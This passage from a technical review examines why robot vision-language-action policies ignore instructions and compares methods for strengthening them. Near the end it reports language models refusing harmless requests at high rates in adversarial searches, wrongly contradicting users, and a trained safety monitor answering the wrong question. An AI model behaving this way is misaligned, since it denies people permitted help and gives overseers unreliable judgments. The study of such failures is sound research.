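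In the block demonstrations, however, several colours were always on the table together, and the vegetable demonstrations shared one scene. The data therefore already required the policy to use its instruction. These results suggest that LangForce helps a policy connect words with objects, but they don't test the case it was designed for, where the policy can infer the task from the scene alone.

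*APT* reports an independent test of LangForce on *LIBERO-PRO*, in which it averaged 21% when the goal changed and 7% when objects had moved. The paper lists π0.5 at about 1% and 21%, and concludes that LangForce is more sensitive to language but adapts less well to what it sees. But that 1% matches the leaderboard score affected by the file-name fault. With the instructions delivered correctly, Chen and colleagues measured π0.5 at 26% on changed goals and 27% on moved objects. LangForce therefore looks no better than π0.5 when the goal changes and considerably worse when objects move. The two policies differ in much more than the loss, so comparing them tells us little about what LangForce added to its own baseline.

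### Task scrubbing

In task scrubbing, which Gerigk and colleagues developed, a small classifier receives the average of the policy's visual features during training and tries to name the task. The total loss is

L = L_action + w × L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error and w is a weight. The classifier learns to reduce L_task in the normal way. Before the gradient reaches the part of the network that produces the visual features, a gradient-reversal layer flips its sign, so that part learns to make the classifier fail.

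The table shows results before and after scrubbing. In the crossed trials, the cue pointed to one task and the instruction described the other. Simulated results are averages of three training runs, and each real-robot result comes from a single run.

| Cue | Policy | Success, crossed pairing | Shortcut rate, crossed pairing | Success, usual pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | SmolVLA | 10%, 73% | 0%, 0% | 62%, 74% |
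| Camera angle | MiniVLA | 0%, 26% | 100%, 0% | 50%, 44% |
| Camera angle | π0 | 0%, 48% | 99%, 0% | 70%, 69% |
| Camera angle | π0.5 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 28% | 66%, 45% |
| Background | SmolVLA | 5%, 86% | 0%, 0% | 98%, 95% |
| Background | SmolVLA, random action expert | 0%, 45% | 100%, 0% | 95%, 50% |
| Background | π0 | 0%, 62% | 100%, 0% | 94%, 85% |
| Background | π0.5 | 0%, 39% | 100%, 39% | 97%, 57% |
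| Cup colour and towel, real robot | SmolVLA | 47.5%, 92.5% | 27.5%, 0% | 100%, 97.5% |
| Cup colour and towel, real robot | SmolVLA with SmolVLM1 | 0%, 100% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 97.5% |

The training data still contained no crossed demonstrations, so the instruction remained redundant. These results are therefore good evidence that a loss can change which of two redundant inputs a policy uses. SmolVLA's improvement needs another explanation, because it never took the shortcut in simulation. Scrubbing may have made its movements less dependent on the camera angle or background.

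The method was less reliable for π0.5. With the camera cue, one of its three training runs still took the shortcut in about 90% of crossed trials, and its success on ordinary trials fell by 21 points. The SmolVLA variant with a random action expert had similarly uneven results with the background cue.

The visual features still seem to contain information that distinguishes the tasks. Removing all of it could also remove information the robot needs for moving. By the end of training, the classifier's accuracy had dropped to chance or below, yet a new linear classifier trained afterwards could still tell the tasks apart. Gerigk and colleagues attribute this to the visual features continually changing to defeat the current classifier. The task signal in those features therefore shifts while the policy is learning to act, whereas the words of the instruction stay the same.

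Directly penalising the policy for attending to the image worked less well. π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials and succeeded in only 3%. How much a network attends to an input is evidently a poor measure of how much that input controls the action.

Scrubbing faces two obstacles to wider use. The best weight w ranged from 0.175 to 12, and Gerigk and colleagues chose it partly by success on crossed trials, so a developer would need such trials to tune the method. They also tested only pairs of tasks, with cues that a policy can safely ignore, such as a background colour, rather than cues it needs, such as the position of a drawer.

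### Freezing or insulating the backbone

The pretrained vision-language model inside a VLA, or backbone, already connects "stove" with pictures of stoves. Freezing the backbone during robot training preserves that knowledge but also prevents it from learning features that control needs. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) reports that a policy with a frozen backbone scored 0% at folding shirts.

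Freezing the backbone doesn't necessarily help with language either. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, trained a small policy with and without a frozen backbone. On reworded instructions, the frozen version succeeded 56.0% of the time and the unfrozen one 91.1%. The frozen version scored 89.4% on the standard Spatial suite, so here the rewording does seem to have affected the policy's behavior. A frozen backbone may still represent the words well, but the action network has to learn from the robot data how to use them.

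Driess and colleagues propose knowledge insulation, which trains the backbone on robot data but uses a stop-gradient to keep the action expert's errors from changing it. The backbone learns to predict movements as discrete tokens, with the same kind of loss as for text. Meanwhile, the action expert learns to produce continuous movements from the backbone's features, and the robot uses only these. The backbone can also keep training on captions and questions about images.

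Driess and colleagues separately scored how often the policy attempted what it was told to do and how much of the task it completed. When the robot had to put requested items in a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, insulated policies followed instructions better than π0 or a version without the stop-gradient. When the task was clearing a table, a version without the stop-gradient also followed instructions well if it also trained on the captions and questions. Either the stop-gradient or the image-and-text data can therefore protect instruction following to some extent, and the data were particularly important for unfamiliar objects.

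Other groups' results are less favourable. Blocking gradients alone made little difference in *APT*'s pick-and-place tests. Dalal and colleagues combined insulation with image-and-text data and scored 53.6% on reworded instructions, well below ordinary training. However, they built their own version on a half-billion-parameter backbone and used it only for a short fine-tuning run, whereas Driess's group at Physical Intelligence trained on large collections of robot data.

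Even in the original work, the policy sometimes ignored its instruction. Driess and colleagues think correlations in the robot data are the likely reason. The results for π0.5 fit that view. Its developers used a closely related recipe, but after fine-tuning on the two tasks with different camera angles, π0.5 followed the camera angle instead of the instruction in every crossed trial.

### Training the action expert first

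To avoid introducing instructions while the action expert is still untrained, *APT* first teaches it to predict movements from the features of a frozen backbone, with the instruction masked out. Training then adds new layers that can use the instruction, and adjusts the whole network. Adding the first stage raised success with unfamiliar objects and containers in the simulated pick-and-place tests, although it seems risky to start by building the images-only policy that other methods try to avoid.

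On a real robot, *APT*'s policy picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 11 for π0.5. When the containers and surroundings were also unfamiliar, *APT*'s policy succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 16. Both policies handled familiar tasks well when given one instruction at a time, but π0.5 nearly always failed when a prompt described two tasks. It kept putting everything in the storage box, following only the first half of the prompt.

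The advantage over π0.5 is less clear in LIBERO. *APT*'s better policy averaged 28% on changed goals and 27% on moved objects, almost the same as π0.5 scored in Chen and colleagues' corrected tests. *APT*'s main comparison on LIBERO therefore depends heavily on the scores affected by the file-name fault.

Pretraining can also leave out the images instead of the instructions, as the title of *LA4VLA* (2026) suggests with "Learning to Act without Seeing".

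### Anchoring the backbone and naming the movement

Dalal and colleagues let action gradients update the backbone but limit how far its features drift. They keep a frozen copy of the original vision-language model and give it the same images and instructions. The anchoring loss is the mean squared difference between the two models' internal states for the image and text tokens, averaged over all layers.

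They add an alignment loss that connects words with movements. A simple program finds the main direction of each recorded movement and labels it "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" or "backward". The backbone has to predict that word from the same input that the policy uses to choose its movement. The total is

L = L_action + 0.05 × L_anchor + 0.02 × L_align

| Training | Reworded instruction | Objects with a new appearance | Objects in swapped positions | Average |
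|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 89.6% | 2.3% | 61.0% |
| Both added losses | 97.0% | 96.2% | 22.6% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement on this benchmark came from cases where objects were moved but the instruction stayed the same. Performance on reworded instructions rose by six points, and five repeated training runs gave nearly the same figures. Anchoring alone raised the average to 68.1%, and alignment alone raised it to 65.9%.

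False labels cancelled the benefit of anchoring. When Dalal and colleagues kept the anchoring but swapped the labels, so that moving forward counted as "right", the average was only 61.4%. This suggests that the alignment loss does more than add a classification task.

A test with two mugs is more relevant to instruction following. The demonstrations for this task always asked for the green mug, so the policy could learn the task without reading the colour in the instruction. The experimenters then rearranged the scene and asked for the pink mug. The ordinary policy picked up the green mug in 90% of 20 trials. The policy with both losses picked up the pink one every time, but got it onto the plate in only 40% of trials.

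The demonstrations contained no information about what "pink" means, so the policy must have drawn on its backbone's pretraining. A loss that preserves pretrained knowledge can use information that the robot dataset lacks. This worked here partly because picking up a pink mug takes much the same movement as picking up a green one. In a similar test, with a green cable holder in place of the red one from training, the loss raised success at inserting a cable from 10% to 50%. Only one holder was present, so that result is evidence of better recognition or control, but doesn't show that the policy used the instruction to choose between objects.

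Dalal and colleagues also sorted the failures in their single-arm tests by cause. With the added losses, failures where the arm approached the wrong object fell from 10 to 1, and those where it confused similar-looking objects fell from 7 to 0. Failures where the arm ignored the scene and repeated a trained movement fell only from 15 to 9.

### Data and training method, tested separately

Chen and colleagues measured how much comes from added data and how much from the way a policy trains on it. They either mixed their mirrored demonstrations into the training data at random or trained on each demonstration and its counterpart in the same update:

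L = loss(o, l, a) + loss(o′, l, a′)

Here o′ is the mirrored scene and a′ is the movement it requires. On LIBERO tasks with moved objects, π0.5 averaged 36% with the original data, 56% with the added data, and 59% with both the added data and pairing. On a real arm, with 400 demonstrations in each case, it reached objects in new positions in 3, 30, and 35 of 40 trials, respectively.

Pairing helped more when suitable examples were already in the data. CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of five-task sequences, has demonstrations of the same instruction in different scenes. Pairing these existing demonstrations raised the share of completed sequences from 58% to 76%, although each figure comes from a single training run.

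When asked to put the bowl somewhere new, the original policy put it in the usual place in 29 of 30 trials, and the policy trained with mirrored pairs did so in three. But the mirrored pairs didn't help with distinctions missing from the demonstrations. When the new instruction named a different object, both policies still picked up the bowl. Every instruction in that suite mentions the bowl, and mirroring a scene doesn't change that.

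### Cost and evidence from real robots

| Method | Needed besides the demonstrations | Extra training cost | Real-robot successes, without and with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangForce | Nothing | Small, according to Lian and colleagues | Unfamiliar red block: 2 and 9 of 30 |
| Task scrubbing | Task labels, and crossed trials for tuning | Negligible per run | Crossed cup trials, SmolVLM1 version: 0 and 40 of 40 |
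| Knowledge insulation | Image-and-text data for the best results | About 20% more computation per step | Better instruction following with items in a drawer |
| Anchoring and alignment | Nothing | 28% more time per step | Picking up the pink mug: at most 2, and 20 of 20 |
| Paired updates | Matching demonstrations that need different movements | No extra loss to compute | New positions: 30 and 35 of 40 |

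Compute per step can be a misleading guide to total compute. Driess and colleagues report that π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as their insulated policy to reach similar performance, which more than makes up for the insulated policy's extra 20% per step. For scrubbing, finding a good weight for each policy could easily take more compute than the extra loss.

The success counts come from different robots and tasks, so we can't use them to rank the methods. Only the cup and mug tests changed a part of the instruction that the demonstrations never required the policy to use. The cup result comes from one training run, and the mug result from 20 trials.

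## Can an instruction be given more weight at run time, and when does that fail?

A developer can give an instruction more weight without retraining the policy by comparing what the policy would do with and without the instruction and exaggerating the difference. Researchers call this guidance, and image generators use a version of it to match pictures more closely to their prompts. It works if the policy already responds correctly to its instruction but too weakly. It can't help a policy that ignores its instruction, and it can do harm if the instruction makes the policy repeat an old movement.

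### The guidance formula

Guidance uses the ratio that LangForce aims to increase in training, p(a | o, l) / p(a | o). It is above 1 for actions that the instruction makes more likely and below 1 for actions that it makes less likely. Guidance raises this ratio to a power w and chooses actions in proportion to

p(a | o) × [ p(a | o, l) / p(a | o) ]^w

With w = 1 this is the ordinary policy, and with w = 0 it is the observation-only prior. A larger w gives the instruction more influence.

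Suppose the prior for a scene is 90% left and 10% right. When told to go right, the policy gives left 70% and right 30%, so it still usually goes left. Dividing each direction's probability with the instruction by its prior gives a ratio of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 for right and 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78 for left. Setting w = 2 multiplies each prior by the square of its ratio, which gives 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 for right and 0.9 × 0.78² ≈ 0.54 for left. Dividing by their sum gives right a probability of 0.62.

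| w | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

If the instruction changes nothing, both ratios are 1 and no value of w helps. If it has a very small effect, w must be large, which also amplifies any error in the two estimates. For example, if the instruction raised the probability of going right only from 10% to 12%, w would have to be nearly 11 to make the two directions equally likely. Guidance also can't supply a missing skill, because an action to which the policy gives zero probability stays at zero.

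### Counterfactual action guidance

Fang and colleagues applied this idea to robot arms in February 2026. They tested it on LIBERO-CF, their benchmark of 50 tasks with new requests in familiar scenes. Some requests are for objects that were only in the background during training, and others are for objects the policy never saw during fine-tuning.

Many robot policies output a movement rather than a list of probabilities, so the method works on the movements:

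guided movement = a₀ + w (a₁ − a₀)

Here a₁ is the predicted movement with the instruction and a₀ is the one without it. This agrees with the probability formula if both predictions are bell curves of the same width. It fits less well if the policy is choosing between two separate places. If the hand would move 10 cm to the left without the instruction and 10 cm to the right with it, a weight of 1.5 sends it 20 cm to the right, which may be past the object.

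The training-free method of getting a₀ runs the same policy with a blank instruction. The other method trains a second network on images alone. Each table cell gives the results without guidance, with the training-free method and with the second network. The weight was 3 for OpenVLA-OFT and 1.5 for the others.

| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the request | Did the old task instead |
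|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7%, 5.8%, 11.3% | 0.4%, 0.9%, 2.1% | 78.6%, 76.3%, 41.0% |
| π0 | 28.8%, 31.9%, 37.3% | 9.6%, 9.6%, 10.4% | 45.0%, 27.6%, 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 30.8%, 40.5%, 46.3% | 13.2%, 16.8%, 21.7% | 60.9%, 43.5%, 36.2% |
| X-VLA | 37.3%, 39.7%, 41.0% | 13.8%, 19.5%, 17.1% | 39.3%, 42.6%, 31.1% |

Guidance was better at stopping the old task than at producing the new one. With the second network, the share of trials in which π0.5 did the old task fell by 25 percentage points, but the share in which it completed the request rose by only 8.5 points. When OpenVLA-OFT was asked for a different grocery item, guidance reduced how often it did the old task from 97.6% to 57.0%, but it never completed the request, with or without guidance. Two separately trained networks will differ a little even if neither uses the instruction, so a weight of 3 may simply have magnified those differences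 until the robot failed.

The second network usually worked better than a blank instruction, probably because a blank instruction gives a poor estimate of the prior. π0 completed only 26.8% of the ordinary Object tasks with no instruction, although the image is enough to identify the task. Image generators usually get both predictions from one network by removing the prompt from some training examples. When Fang and colleagues tried this with π0.5, the policy apparently learned from those examples to act without instructions. It touched the requested object in 9.5% of trials on one suite, compared with 39.3% without guidance.

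The real-robot results were better. Each of six scenes had one familiar task with 20 demonstrations and two less familiar tasks with one demonstration each, or none if the objects were unfamiliar. Adding up the published counts shows that guidance raised π0.5's successes from 46 to 73 of 120 on the less familiar tasks and from 48 to 52 of 60 on the familiar ones. Guidance helped least when the robot had to choose among identical cups. When told to pick up the left one, the robot went for the middle cup in eight of ten trials without guidance and in seven with it.

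A few more demonstrations did about as much as guidance. On four of these tasks, Fang and colleagues varied how many demonstrations the policy had of each:

| Demonstrations of each task | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

A developer who can easily record a second demonstration may not need guidance, though the two work well together. Guidance also increased the time needed to predict each short sequence of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the version with a second network nearly doubled the memory needed.

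### Residual steering

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, combines nearly the same formula with training on paraphrases. Its residual steering computes

s(a | o, ∅) + γ [ s(a | o, l) − s(a | o, ∅) ]

where s is the network's score for an action, ∅ is a blank instruction and γ is the weight. If the scores are log-probabilities, this is the logarithm of the guidance formula.

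The main test averages success over nine kinds of instruction. Some keep the request, such as the original wording and paraphrases. Others remove most or all of it by masking words, leaving the instruction blank or replacing it with "do something". Steering raised π0's average from 52.4% to 64.5%, and adding paraphrase training raised it to 82.2%. The same two steps raised π0.5's average from 75.9% to 84.4% and then to 87.0%.

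Much of this gain comes from succeeding without an instruction. Steering raised π0.5's success rate on blank instructions from 50.1% to 70.5%. With steering, the rate was 87.0% on Spatial, 99.4% on Object, 10.8% on Goal and 84.8% on Long, close to what Lian and colleagues found for a policy that had never seen an instruction. These successes are not evidence that π0.5 follows instructions, because it was doing the usual task without being asked. According to the paper, steering may make the policy hesitate when told only to "do something", but success with that instruction also rose, from 46.9% to 69.1%.

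The steering formula can't have produced the gain on blank instructions, because when l is blank, the two scores are identical and γ has no effect. Success on blank instructions stayed between 68.8% and 70.5% as γ went from 1.05 to 3. The network itself must have changed, presumably because its training included examples without instructions. Even with γ at 1.05, which is almost no steering, π0.5 averaged 84.3% over the nine kinds, half a point below the best setting.

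Tests on Goal are more relevant to language because the image doesn't reveal the task. Averaged over five kinds of rewording that kept the request's meaning, π0's success rate rose from 45.1% to 49.3% with steering and to 66.8% with paraphrase training. For π0.5, neither method made much difference alone, and the two together added three percentage points. Both policies still struggled with indirect descriptions. When the wine bottle was described as a sealed container for grape-based drinks, π0.5 succeeded about 30% of the time regardless of method.

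*Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports more favorable results from an independent test of the complete method. The method completed 37.1% of tasks with a changed goal, compared with 29.6% for ordinary π0.5, and 46.1% of tasks with moved objects, compared with 31.7%. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from steering.

### Attention recalibration

A transformer, the kind of network inside these policies, uses attention to set how much each part of its input contributes to the next layer. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of attention whatever they contain. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, propose moving some of that attention to the instruction while the robot runs. Their method identifies sinks by their unusually large internal activations,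 then selects the parts of the network that combine images with text. In those parts, it cuts the attention each text sink receives by 40% and divides the freed attention among the other text tokens.

The paper attributes ignored instructions to images receiving too much attention. As the equations are written, however, this step only moves attention from some text tokens to others, so text as a whole gets no more attention in that layer. The method may still help by emphasising the informative words. For π0, the researchers used a different, contrastive procedure, which they describe only briefly.

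Zhang and colleagues tested it on ICBench, which changes the instructions for 30 LIBERO tasks to make them impossible to carry out. A request for the black bowl might become one for a white bowl that isn't there, or "on" might become "under". If the robot completes the original task anyway, they count that as ignoring language. The table gives the range over four kinds of contradiction on the Goal suite.

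| Policy | Ordinary instruction | Contradictory instruction | Contradictory instruction, with recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 95.8% | 76.4% to 90.2% | 36.4% to 46.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 90.2% to 98.4% | 58.4% to 70.2% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 90.4% to 94.2% | 82.8% to 96.2% |

Success with ordinary instructions hardly changed on Goal. The largest loss anywhere was four points, for π0.5 on Object.

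These scores don't show that the policies ignored their instructions. OpenVLA-OFT depended entirely on its instruction in Li and colleagues' wrong-instruction test on Goal. On ICBench, it evidently used most of the instruction but disregarded the contradictory word. A person who is asked for the white bowl but sees only a black one might also fetch the black one.

A lower score after recalibration is also ambiguous. The policy may be responding to the contradiction, or it may have become more sensitive to any unfamiliar wording. Testing it on harmless paraphrases would help distinguish the two explanations. The real-robot test has the same limitation. With recalibration, π0 stopped putting a blue cube in a drawer when given a contradictory request, and instead hovered or closed its gripper on air. That may be safer than completing the wrong task, but it doesn't show that the policy could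 carry out a different, feasible request.

### Instructions that retrieve old movements

Some policies respond strongly to their instructions but use them to recall a movement or location from training. Chen and colleagues documented this in September 2026 by watching 381 trials in which they had changed π0.5's instruction or its scene. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of trials, did another task from its training in 15%, and combined parts of trained tasks in 1%. It did what the new situation required, or nearly did, in 27%, and showed no recognisable plan in 4%.

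The 15% is hard to explain if the policy ignores language. In one set of 30 trials on Goal, changing several parts of the instruction made the robot do another trained task 21 times. All Goal tasks share a scene, so the scene couldn't have determined which task the robot did. The evidence is weaker on the other suites because in most failures there the robot repeated the original task, which is also what it would do if the policy ignored the change.

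Chen and colleagues also examined the network's internal state in 45 Goal trials where the robot had done another trained task. They kept the image fixed and compared the state under the altered instruction with the state under each of the ten trained instructions. In 34 trials, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot did. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22. The network had therefore represented the altered instruction as something close to a trained one, and not only because the words overlapped.

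The policy still used its cameras. In nine trials, the experimenters put another object where the requested one usually stood, then shifted it by 10 cm. The robot tracked the shift smoothly every time and picked up the wrong object.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, from November 2026, distinguishes this failure from ignoring the instruction by using tests in which each would send the gripper to a different place. Suppose a scene always came with a request for soup in training, and someone now asks for butter. The butter is in the scene, but not where it stood in the butter demonstrations. A policy that follows the scene goes to the soup, one that recalls a location goes to the butter's old place, and one that finds the named object goes to the butter. The table shows where six policies first closed the gripper.

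| Policy | Episodes | Scene's usual target | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

All six would score close to zero on a test that counted only whether the robot reached the requested object. The instruction had no effect on the first two, but it almost completely determined where π0 went.

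This also complicates the LIBERO-CF results. In the Object suite, the target is always in one of two places. If the butter and the soup were in the same place in their respective demonstrations, a robot asked for the butter could go to where it remembered the butter being, pick up the soup, and appear to have ignored the request. In some of the trials that Fang and colleagues counted as the robot doing the old task, it may therefore have been going to the requested object's remembered location.

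### When more weight makes reaching worse

Guidance amplifies the whole effect of an instruction, including any part that sends the robot to the wrong place. Suppose the soup has moved. Without an instruction, a policy is equally likely to go to the soup's old place or its new one. When told to fetch the soup, it goes to the old place 70% of the time and the new one 30%. Guidance with w = 2 lowers the chance of reaching the soup from 30% to 16%, and w = 3 lowers it to 7%. The probabilities are the same as in the first example, but here the instruction makes the right choice less likely, and giving it more weight lowers the chance further.

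*Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports a real case of this. When the alphabet soup was moved, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 episodes without guidance, but in only five with the training-free version of counterfactual action guidance. In most of the other 45, the gripper closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been. Guidance helped the robot reach the orange juice, however, so the average over all moved objects fell only slightly, from 62.6% to 61.1%. Success on the standard LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised success from 12.3% to 17.9%, which supports Fang and colleagues' original result.

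The remedy in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* treats the two effects of the instruction separately. Blocking the image part of π0.5 from reading the instruction had stopped it from reaching moved objects, while blocking the action part from reading it directly had helped. Pathway-separated guidance uses these blocks to measure each effect. At each step in generating a movement, the method replaces the predicted change v with

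v + 5 v_g − v_d

Here v_g is the change in v when the image part can read the names of objects, and v_d is the change when the action part can read the instruction directly. The method therefore strengthens v_g, which helps the policy find the object, and removes v_d, which leads it to the object's old location.

| Test, success rate | π0.5 | With counterfactual action guidance | With pathway-separated guidance |
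|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| Moved objects, Object suite | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Moved objects, three suites | 31.7% | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| Changed goals, three suites | 29.6% | 32.1% | 34.3% |
| LIBERO-CF, three suites | 12.3% | 17.9% | 18.2% |

The researchers chose the multiplier of 5 partly by using tasks that are also in this test. On tasks and starting positions not used in that choice, the success rate with moved objects still rose from 13.9% to 28.2%. The gains on changed goals were much smaller.

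The method seems to work only if the network can find the object from its name, at least when the object has moved far. In the main test of moved objects, it didn't help with the barbecue sauce, whose name didn't direct π0.5's attention to the right bottle. When the sauce had moved only 12 cm, the method raised the share of episodes in which the gripper reached it from 50% to 100%. The method did almost nothing for π0, which reached the moved object in six of 500 episodes and never completed the task.

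Chen and colleagues instead retrain the policy with their mirrored scenes. In the same 381 situations, their retrained π0.5 did what was required, or nearly did, in 48% of trials, compared with 27% for the original policy. The original was also fine-tuned with a different procedure, so the new data may not account for the whole difference. Adding demonstrations of the usual kind didn't close the gap. Using all the original LIBERO data rather than a quarter of it didn't improve success with moved objects on three of the four suites, and reduced it on the fourth.

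The mirrored scenes also have to look different from the originals. The first attempt on Object mirrored each scene from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. The policy then had two movements for what looked like one scene, and its success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right instead, or also shifting the scene, solved the problem.

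### Which tool suits which failure

| What the policy does | Suitable tool |
|---|---|
| Acts the same whatever the instruction | New demonstrations or a different training loss |
| Responds to the instruction, but usually does the scene's old task | Counterfactual action guidance |
| Does the right task only with familiar wording | Training on paraphrases |
| Can find the named object, but usually goes to its old place | Pathway-separated guidance |
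| Goes to the old place and can't find the named object | Demonstrations with the object in different places |
| Carries out the feasible part of an impossible request | Attention recalibration, if stopping is the aim |

A developer can check whether guidance has anything to amplify by giving the policy different instructions for the same image and comparing its first movements. Guidance won't help if the movements hardly differ. If they do differ, the developer can move the requested object to see whether the instruction sends the arm to the object or to its old place. Ji and colleagues' edits to world action models avoid that ambiguity but require someone to supply the object's location. The developer may also want to repeat the check for each object, because the word "butter" directed π0.5's attention to the moved packet, but the same didn't happen for the barbecue sauce.

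## Do language models learn to ignore instructions in the same way?

Like a robot, a language model can learn to ignore part of its prompt if something else was enough to predict the right reply in training. But language models train on far more varied instructions than robots, so the failure tends to affect particular kinds of prompt rather than the whole policy.

Narrow training can cause almost exactly the same failure in language models as in the kitchen example. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), a model trained to flag harmful requests kept answering "yes" for those requests when it was asked instead whether the user was French.

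### What can replace the instruction

If every training prompt in a certain style asks for computer code, the model can learn to produce code from the style alone, without using the words that ask for it. When a later prompt in that style asks for something else, the model may still write code, just as a policy may go to the drawer when asked for the stove in the drawer kitchen.

A language model can also use facts it memorised in pretraining instead of part of the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains a document and a question about it. If the model gives the right answer a probability q without the document, reading the document can lower the training loss by at most log₂(1/q) bits. That is 0.15 bits for a well-known fact with q = 0.9, and 6.6 bits for a figure from a private spreadsheet with q = 0.01. Because q depends on what the model has memorised, a document that is redundant for one model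 may be necessary for another.

### A search for misplaced habits

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these datasets chunks and show that models also learn the chunks' accidental features. Robot data has a similar problem, because a camera angle can reveal which sub-dataset a scene resembles.

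Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, answered no to "Is 5+8=13?" and then gave 13 as the correct sum. The error depended on wording. The model wrongly answered no about 2+5=7 in all 20 trials when the question began "Is it correct that", but in none when it began "Is it true that". The training data isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which examples caused the error.

Only some of these failures break an explicit instruction. In one of Murray and colleagues' examples, the model was prompted to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, but it gave a long answer with code.

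Their search tool, SURF, needs only the model's replies. It starts from a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a large list of attributes that a prompt might have, such as being in Russian. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick up to five attributes and have a language model write a prompt that has all of them.
2. Give the prompt to the model under test, and have another model score the reply from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.
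3. Keep the highest-scoring prompts, and give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it.
4. Pick the next attributes in proportion to their weights.

The table shows how many of the 75 prompts left at the end of each search produced the failure.

| Model | Unneeded code | Analysis that overlooks the user's distress or other needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
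|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 91% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 60% | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

These rates are based on the worst prompts SURF found, so they don't measure how often a model fails in everyday use. With typical settings, SURF runs 15 searches in parallel, each trying 360 new prompts per round for up to 20 rounds, or as many as 108,000 prompts in total. A model that refused one harmless prompt in a thousand could therefore still score 100%. A score of zero doesn't rule out a failure, because the search may have missed it. SURF's attributes also came from Tülu 3's training data, which may have made that model's failures easier to find.

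The failures do recur, though. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. The average failure rate was usually in the tens of percent, except in a search for unwanted mathematics, which had found little to begin with.

The commercial models in the table date from late 2025, so the results may not hold for newer frontier models. The searches also ran without a system prompt, the set of standing instructions that an assistant usually receives before a conversation. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude, failures became much rarer but did not disappear.

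### Tracing a failure to its data

The research institute Ai2 released all the training data for its open model Tülu 3, including about 940,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. Murray and colleagues' second tool, TURF, searches that data for the source of a failure. A language model lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every reply. Given a faulty reply, TURF finds the 1,000 closest matches among the training replies to the feature that made it faulty. It then checks which attribute of the faulty reply's prompt is most common among the training prompts paired with those matches.

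For example, when a prompt uses formal vocabulary, Tülu 3 sometimes writes code that nobody requested. TURF attributed 831 of the 1,000 matches to elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset.

A match like this is only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also altered the prompts. They reformatted 1,500 reasoning questions to look like the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training data, which call for answers such as just "yes" or "no". Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which wasn't trained on that data, barely changed.

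The strongest evidence comes from changing the training data. One of Tülu 3's datasets teaches the model to reject false premises. About 250 of its prompts ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true premises in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

Within those 250 prompts, the format alone predicts a rejection, so a model gains nothing by checking the claim. Adding 25 true inventions would leave 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the right reply, as much as the few crossed demonstrations left in the two kitchens. Murray and colleagues trained models with varying numbers of false and true claims. Removing false claims or adding true ones made the models less likely to deny true inventions. The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims throughout,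 so fixing the shortcut preserved the behaviour the developers wanted.

Leaving out the rest of that dataset also made the models less likely to deny true inventions, so examples in other formats can contribute to a habit. These experiments didn't include the full reinforcement learning that normally follows. In Tülu 3 itself, that later training strengthened some learned correlations and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. Murray and colleagues found the correlations they compared across model sizes in all three versions, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

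### Memory instead of the document

Two papers from 2024 found that training a model to follow instructions can make it rely less on text in the prompt, usually a document. The document corresponds more closely to a robot's observation than to its instruction, but the explanation is again that the model often didn't need the text during training.

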